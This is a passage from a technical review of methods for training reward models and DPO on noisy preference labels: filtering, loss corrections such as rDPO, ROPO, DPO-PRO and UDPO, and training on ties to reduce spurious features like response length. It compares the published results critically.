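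Rewarding the models for disagreeing multiplied the spread of late-branching pairs by 2.3 to 2.7, but it made the members' individual predictions worse. This loss of accuracy offset 93 to 106% of the added spread, so the combined prediction hardly improved. More disagreement therefore does not necessarily give a better estimate of what the models don't know.

### What carries over to preference data

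The split between visible and invisible loss applies exactly to preference pairs. A pair has two possible outcomes, and averaging the logarithms of their probabilities is the same as averaging the reward models' margins. In the example above, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 correspond to margins of 2.2 and 0. Their average is 1.1, which gives 0.75 again. For small disagreements,

$$\text{spread} \approx \tfrac12\,p(1-p)\,\mathrm{Var}(m)$$

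where $p$ is the combined probability and $\mathrm{Var}(m)$ the variance of the margins.

The exponents may not apply to reward models, which Ravanbakhsh and colleagues did not study. If reward models followed the same law with an exponent of 0.15, making them ten times larger would reduce the standard deviation of the margins by about 16% at the same preference probability. A fixed cut-off for disagreement would then flag fewer of the same pairs. A developer who moves to a larger model should therefore set a new cut-off or flag a fixed share of pairs.

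The late-branching result supports Gleave and Irving's suspicion that reward models built on one pretrained network are too similar, but it can't be used to estimate how much disagreement they lose. Preference tuning is a tiny fraction of total training, far outside the range tested in the branching experiments. It also teaches a new task, often through heads with different random starting weights, so the models could agree closely about the next token and still disagree about which response is better.

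The visible share would also be harder to estimate. If every pair had a true margin of 1, a perfect reward model would have a loss of 0.58 (the floor) and guessing would give 0.69, so all the avoidable loss would lie in that narrow gap. For a reward model with a loss of 0.62 and a spread of 0.01, the visible share would be 25% if the floor were 0.58, but 14% if it were 0.55. Poor calibration would add to the difficulty, because an ECE near 0.10, at the upper end of what *RewardUQ* found, would mean that some of the avoidable loss came from badly scaled probabilities.

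Scores on a benchmark such as RewardBench depend on one label per pair, and that label may be wrong. Suppose 5% of the labels in a test set of 1,000 pairs are wrong, and a reward model confidently picks the better response every time. The test would count 950 of its confident answers as right and 50 as wrong, and its ranking score would fall from 1 to 0.78. A model that had learned the labellers' mistakes could still score 1.

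*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that people disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts. If errors in test labels follow the same pattern, they will be most common on the pairs where an uncertainty estimate matters most. With several independent labels for each test pair, researchers could make a fairer comparison by checking a predicted preference probability of 0.60 against the share of people who preferred that response.

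## Training on uncertain pairs: dropping, correcting or keeping them

A developer with a doubtful preference pair can drop it, change its label, reduce its weight or adjust the loss to allow for errors. If the two responses are equally good, the developer can also train on the pair as a tie. The best choice depends on how many labels are wrong and whether the errors are random.

### What wrong labels cost

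Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured the cost by corrupting labels whose correct values they knew. A reward model with 11 billion parameters defined the better response in each pair. The researchers then made 5 to 50% of the labels wrong, using one of three kinds of noise:

- random noise, which flips every label with the same probability
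- stochastic noise, which flips labels more often when the two scores are close
- Gaussian noise, which adds a random error to each score, as an inaccurate reward model would

One study used DPO to tune a 770-million-parameter model on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's helpfulness data. When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, another 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate against the untuned model by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Tuning still helped at 45% noise but made the model worse at 50%, where the labels contain no information. The kind of noise made no significant difference.

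Filtering the training pairs helped, but a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model and more dropout did not. The researchers kept only pairs in which the better response had at least a given probability of winning under the Bradley-Terry model. A threshold of 0.8 removed over half the pairs but improved results at every level of stochastic and Gaussian noise. A threshold of 0.99 left too little data.

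Filtering did not help against random noise, because this filter uses the size of the score gap but not which response the label favours, and random flips are as common among clear pairs as among close ones. Stochastic noise reverses labels more often in close pairs. At an overall rate of 20% on the summaries, it reverses about 36% of labels when the gap is 0.5 and 3% when the gap is 3.

A filter that compared each label with the sign of the score gap would have caught every random flip, because the same reward model produced the scores and defined the correct answers. Real scores are less reliable. The study concluded that filtering was the most effective remedy, but it tested only DPO's standard loss, which later work changed.

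### Four ways to treat a doubtful pair

Let $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$ be the usual loss for a pair with margin $m$.

| Treatment | Loss | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the pair | $0$ | a flag for each pair |
| Flip the label | $\ell(-m)$ | a flag for each pair |
| Reduce the weight | $w\,\ell(m)$, with $0<w<1$ | a score for each pair |
| Correct for a flip rate $\varepsilon$ | $\dfrac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$ | one overall rate |

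Flipping a label makes sense only if it is more likely wrong than right. In the earlier example with 10% reversed labels, that was true at a margin of −3 but not at −1. Asking someone to judge the pair again is safer but requires another label.

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan introduced the corrected loss for DPO in 2024 and called it rDPO. With a flip rate of 0.2, the corrected loss for a pair with margin $m$ is $(0.8\,\ell(m) - 0.2\,\ell(-m))/0.6$.

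| | Ordinary loss | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label (80% of cases) | 0.05 | −0.95 |
| Flipped label (20% of cases) | 3.05 | 4.05 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Standard deviation | 1.20 | 2.00 |

The average of the corrected loss equals the ordinary loss on the correct label, 0.05. This holds for any margin and any flip rate below one half. Averaging over the two cases gives

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\big[(1-\varepsilon)\ell(m)-\varepsilon\ell(-m)\big]+\varepsilon\big[(1-\varepsilon)\ell(-m)-\varepsilon\ell(m)\big]}{1-2\varepsilon} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2}{1-2\varepsilon}\,\ell(m) = \ell(m)$$

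The terms in $\ell(-m)$ cancel, and $(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2$ is $1-2\varepsilon$.

Correcting the loss increases its variance. Because $\ell(-m) = \ell(m) + m$, a flip changes the ordinary loss by $m$ and the corrected loss by $m/(1-2\varepsilon)$. The variance due to flips therefore grows by a factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, which is 2.8 at a flip rate of 0.2 and 25 at 0.4.

The corrected loss also has no lower limit. At a flip rate of 0.2 it simplifies to $\ell(m) - m/3$, which keeps falling as the margin $m$ grows. Across many similar pairs, the flipped labels counteract this fall. But a large model that can memorise individual labels can lower the loss indefinitely by widening every margin, including those of mislabelled pairs.

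Label smoothing, known as cDPO when used with DPO, looks similar but has the opposite effect. Its loss is $(1-\varepsilon)\ell(m) + \varepsilon\ell(-m)$, which makes the model less confident than the labels. If 20% of labels are flipped, ordinary training on a pair with a clear winner gives that winner a probability of 0.80. Smoothing with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ reduces this to 0.68, which is further from the true probability.

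### Uncertainty penalties and ROPO

In *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024) reduced the influence of doubtful pairs. They used an ensemble of reward models with LoRA adapters to estimate an uncertainty $u$ for each response. One version of their method subtracts $u$ from the response's reward, which changes the margin $m$ in the DPO loss to $m + u_w - u_l$, where $u_w$ and $u_l$ are the uncertainties of the chosen and rejected responses. An uncertain chosen response therefore has less effect on training, but the penalty cancels out if both responses are equally uncertain.

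Their preferred version avoids the cancellation by multiplying each response's implicit reward by $e^{-u/\tau}$, where $\tau$ sets the strength. If this factor is 0.5 for both responses, the gradient weight at a margin of −3 falls from 0.95 to 0.41. At a margin of 3 it rises from 0.05 to 0.09, because the halved margin is that of a pair the model has learned less well. They report that, in tests with GPT-2 Medium on Anthropic's data, this version had better overall results than ordinary DPO and gave better responses to prompts whose training pairs were highly uncertain. GPT-2 Medium is a small model from 2019, so these results are weak evidence about current models.

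*ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) needs neither an ensemble nor a separate reward model. It adds a multiple of $\sigma(-m)$ to the DPO loss, which reduces the gradient weight when the model strongly contradicts a label. It also periodically drops the 20% of pairs with the highest loss. For each dropped prompt, it generates new responses, pairs each one as the rejected response with an original response, and keeps the new pair with the lowest loss.

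The change in the loss also makes the filter more accurate. In a test on the Reddit summaries, 60% of the pairs with the highest ROPO loss had flipped labels, compared with about 34% of those with the highest DPO loss.

Liang and colleagues tested the parts of ROPO separately by training Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback with some preference labels randomly flipped. They used GPT-4 to compare the trained models' responses with those of an older OpenAI model.

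| Method | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% |
| ROPO's loss only | 89.2% | 87.6% | 86.3% |
| Loss and filter | 89.4% | 88.2% | 88.1% |
| Loss, filter and new responses | 91.1% | 88.6% | 87.7% |

The ROPO paper describes filtering as the most effective part of the method, but when 40% of the labels were flipped at random, the new loss added 3.7 points and the filter only 1.7. Like any filter based on loss, ROPO's can also remove hard pairs with correct labels.

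### DPO-PRO

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed training against the worst plausible error in each preference probability. Their method, DPO-PRO, starts from an estimate $q$ of the probability that response A beats response B. It then moves this estimate in whichever direction increases the current loss:

$$\hat p = q \pm \sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$$

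The constant $\rho$ sets the size of the shift, and $\hat p$ must stay between 0 and 1. Suppose $\rho$ is 0.1 and the model favours A. An estimate of 0.95 falls to 0.88, so the model still learns to prefer A, but with less confidence. An estimate of 0.60 falls to 0.45, but would rise to 0.75 if the model favoured B, so the loss pushes the margin towards zero from either side. At this value of $\rho$, the same happens for every estimate between about 0.35 and 0.65, so DPO-PRO trains on those pairs as ties.

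The researchers tested DPO-PRO by training Phi-3-mini on UltraFeedback. A reward model supplied the probabilities, and they mixed each probability with its opposite to simulate noise. They compared DPO-PRO with DPO and with Dr.DPO, an earlier method that guards against errors in the whole data distribution. The table shows how often a reward model scored the tuned model's response higher than the dataset's chosen response.

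| Method | No noise | 30% noise | 60% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8% | 28.2% | 21.8% |
| Dr.DPO | 29.4% | 29.1% | 21.4% |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho = 0.008$ | 32.6% | 27.8% | 22.0% |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho = 0.1$ | 27.2% | 27.0% | 24.1% |

Kim and colleagues write that DPO-PRO did best on this measure at every noise level, but at 30% noise both alternatives had higher win rates. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, DPO-PRO did best only at 60% noise.

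The result at 60% noise is weak evidence about learning from noisy labels. Mixing in that much of the opposite preference moves every probability to between 0.40 and 0.60, and most then favour the worse response. The model has an advantage at this noise level because $\rho = 0.1$ turns all these pairs into ties, so it learns almost nothing from the misleading data and should stay close to where it started.

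In a second experiment, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters wrote reward functions for a programme that phones expectant and new mothers in India. DPO-PRO's win rate rose from 35.3% without noise to 63.9% with 30% noise, while DPO's fell from 55.0% to 45.0%. Noise should not nearly double a method's win rate, so chance or some other feature of the set-up probably explains part of the difference.

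### The unbiased losses of July 2026

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, returned to random flips. If labels flip at a rate $\varepsilon$, the chance of observing a given label is $(1-\varepsilon)\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\sigma(-m)$. Taking minus the logarithm and leaving out a constant gives their loss:

$$-\log\frac{e^{m}+a}{e^{m}+1}, \qquad a=\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

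The loss is called URM when $m$ comes from a reward model and UDPO when $m$ is the DPO margin. With the right flip rate and enough data, minimizing it gives the correct probabilities. Unlike with rDPO, the average loss does not equal the loss on clean labels, but a single wrong label does much less harm. At a flip rate of 0.2, the loss never exceeds 1.39.

The next table compares how strongly one label moves the model towards the labelled response under each method, leaving out $\beta$. The values are based on a flip rate of 0.2 for methods that need one, and the settings of ROPO's main experiments.

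| Margin | DPO | Smoothing | rDPO | ROPO | UDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.29 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| −6 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.33 | 0.26 | 0.01 |

A label that the model strongly contradicts has more influence under rDPO than under DPO. The correction relies on other pairs with correct labels to outweigh it. UDPO gives almost no weight to such a label, which protects the model from labeling errors but makes the model hard to correct when it is confidently wrong.

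Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-3-1.7B on Anthropic's helpfulness data and Reddit summaries. GPT-5 compared the results with each model's own responses before preference tuning. These are the win rates for Llama:

| Method | Helpfulness, no added flips | Helpfulness, 40% flips | Summaries, no added flips | Summaries, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.4% | 69.8% | 72.2% | 56.1% |
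| Smoothing (cDPO) | 85.3% | 70.9% | 69.6% | 57.0% |
| IPO | 85.6% | 80.0% | 86.5% | 69.3% |
| rDPO | 88.0% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 77.3% |
| Dr.DPO | 88.2% | 81.6% | 86.8% | 82.9% |
| UDPO | 90.8% | 85.6% | 86.3% | 77.2% |

UDPO did best on helpfulness, but Dr.DPO led by almost six points on summaries when 40% of the preference labels were flipped. Averaged over both datasets and all noise levels, UDPO won 79.4% of comparisons for Qwen, Dr.DPO 76.6%, rDPO 74.5% and DPO 65.9%. Reward models trained with URM were also better than ordinary reward models at picking the best of 20 responses. For Llama, their picks had an average win rate of 79.4%, compared with 75.5% for ordinary reward models. For Qwen, the rates were 70.1% and 63.9%. The tables have no error bars.

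The paper attributes UDPO's gains on data without added flips to errors already in the datasets. But on the summaries, UDPO did no better than IPO, a DPO variant that limits overfitting and makes no allowance for flips. Much of UDPO's 14-point lead over DPO there may therefore come from reduced overfitting.

### One overall rate or a score for each pair

Smoothing, rDPO and UDPO need only one number for the whole dataset. DPO-PRO and the uncertainty penalties need a score for every pair or response, which usually means collecting several labels or using an AI judge or an ensemble. When each pair has a single label and no other score, DPO-PRO is identical to DPO. ROPO computes its scores from the model being trained, so it doesn't need extra labels, a judge or an ensemble, but the scores are no more reliable than that model.

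The overall flip rate is rarely known, and labellers' disagreement rates overstate it because they include near ties. Wang and colleagues prove that overestimating the flip rate is harmless for their loss, but they assume that every pair has a response that everyone would prefer. Suppose instead that 70% of people prefer A and nobody makes mistakes. If the developer assumes a flip rate of 0.2, UDPO raises the probability for A to 0.83. If the developer assumes 0.4, the probability rises to 1, because an error rate that high would account for all the disagreement. ROPO's extra term has a similar tendency, since by itself it is lowest when the model is certain of the majority's choice.

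A single error rate also works poorly when errors are concentrated in some pairs. Suppose every pair has a clear winner, but labellers choose the wrong response 5% of the time on the easy half of the data and 35% of the time on the hard half. Correcting with the average rate of 0.2 gives the better response in hard pairs a probability of only 0.75. Assuming a rate of 0.35 would fix this, but it would also give the majority response a probability of 1 in any pair on which people are really divided 65 to 35.

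None of these corrections removes a bias that labellers share. The corrected losses assume that label flips are unrelated to what the responses contain, which is false if labellers tend to choose the longer of two equally good responses.

### Why equally good responses can be useful

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, argue that ties can reduce this kind of bias. They study spurious features, such as length, that tend to accompany good responses in the training data but don't make a response better.

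Their analysis assumes that the score is a weighted sum of fixed features and that margins stay small. Let $\mu$ be the average feature difference between chosen and rejected responses, and $\Sigma$ the average of each difference vector times its transpose. The changes in the weights, $\theta$, then settle where

$$\Sigma\,\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu$$

Take two features, quality and length, with $\beta = 1$. Let the mean square of each difference be 1 and the mean of their product 0.5. If chosen responses are better by 0.4 on average and longer by 0.3, the equations are

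$$\theta_{\text{quality}} + 0.5\,\theta_{\text{length}} = 0.8, \qquad 0.5\,\theta_{\text{quality}} + \theta_{\text{length}} = 0.6$$

and the weights are 0.67 for quality and 0.27 for length. More data from the same source would not change them, because $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ would stay the same.

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues prove that spurious features "generically" receive some weight if they differ on average between chosen and rejected responses, or if they correlate with quality. But there are exceptions. If chosen responses were longer by 0.2 instead of 0.3, the weights would be 0.8 for quality and exactly 0 for length. This happens when labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model and judge only quality, so that chosen responses are longer only because better responses tend to be longer. Even if length correlates with quality, it therefore gets a lasting weight only if the labels favour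 length more than quality explains, or if the model fails to represent quality properly.

Even in the exceptional case, length temporarily gains weight. The first training step changes the weights in proportion to $\mu$, so length gets half as much weight as quality. Only later steps remove the weight on length, and developers often stop preference tuning before it is gone.

Tie training adds pairs that are equally good but differ in spurious features, and labels them at random. Since quality doesn't differ within these pairs, they leave the equation for quality unchanged. Suppose a quarter of the data are ties with a mean squared length difference of 3. The equation for length becomes

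$$0.5\,\theta_{\text{quality}} + 2\,\theta_{\text{length}} = 0.6$$

The weight on length falls from 0.27 to 0.11, and the weight on quality rises from 0.67 to 0.74.

Random labels have this effect because DPO gives more weight to labels that contradict the model. If the model prefers the longer response in a tie, a label for the shorter one gets more weight than a label for the longer one, so random labels push the margin towards zero on average.

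### Experiments with ties

In linear models, the reduction in spurious weights matched the theory. The researchers then trained a small neural network on features mixed so that quality and spurious features were no longer separate inputs. When they reversed the spurious correlations in the test data, the network's accuracy was about 25%, and adding more ordinary training pairs did not help. When ties made up a quarter of the training data, accuracy rose to about 70%.

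In another experiment, a language model chose between two hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while features such as building age and lobby size only correlated with being the better hotel during training.

| Training data | Same correlations | Correlations removed | Correlations reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With ties added | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

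The ties did not have to be exact. Pairs with nearly equal value worked, provided that their spurious features differed strongly.

In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) asked which ties are most useful for training. Averaged over both possible labels, the gradient of a tie is proportional to $\tanh(m/2)$, where $m$ is the model's margin between the two responses. The model therefore learns nothing from a tie whose margin is already zero. The researchers first trained on ordinary pairs, then selected the ties with the largest margins in either direction.

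With 500 ties chosen by this rule, Llama-3.2-1B reached 92.1% accuracy on a similar hotel task with reversed correlations, compared with 74.6% for ties chosen at random. In a second task, where the number of emojis in a response predicted the label, accuracy was 68.4% with the rule and 59.3% with random ties. Both sets of ties were the same size, so the gains did not come from extra data. A rule based on influence functions needed more compute and did no better.

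These experiments used artificial features, which let the researchers construct ties reliably. Ties are harder to make from natural responses, because rewriting an answer to change its length or tone may also change its quality. The 2026 papers do not establish how to produce reliable ties or how many to use.

Evidence from more realistic data is indirect. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examined DPO on response pairs generated by the same two language models. Reward margins and accuracy rose during training, but the tuned model did not improve correspondingly, which suggests that it learned to recognise differences between the two generators instead of quality. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) adds pairs with labels that all point in one direction, chosen to cancel the average style difference in the original data. This can remove a bias that random labels would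 only dilute, but the added pairs must match the bias closely, and the method doesn't remove a correlation between style and factual content.

### Ties and filters

Filters often remove pairs in which the two responses are about equally good. This can help even though adding ties also helps, because the removed pairs were labelled with a winner rather than as ties. Suppose a dataset contains many such pairs, and labellers choose the longer response 65% of the time. Training on these labels teaches the model a margin of about 0.6 in favour of length. Dropping the pairs prevents this, while keeping them and labelling each one in both directions also teaches the model that the extra length is worth nothing.

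If labellers broke ties at random, their labels would already have this effect on average, and dropping the pairs would discard useful information. Recording a tie as a win for one response adds noise if the labeller chose arbitrarily, and bias if the labeller relied on an irrelevant feature.

Filters that select pairs with small margins will miss the most useful ties, which are pairs that people judge equal but the model scores differently. Finding these pairs requires judges who can declare a tie. Ensemble uncertainty is a poor substitute for the judges' labels because it also flags pairs with a clear winner, and training on those as ties would weaken the model's preference for better responses.

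Pairs that people disagree about need separate treatment. If half of users want the long answer about necklaces and half want the short one, a tie label trains the model to favor neither length, even though every user prefers one. None of these studies compared dropping natural near ties with keeping the same pairs and labeling them as ties.
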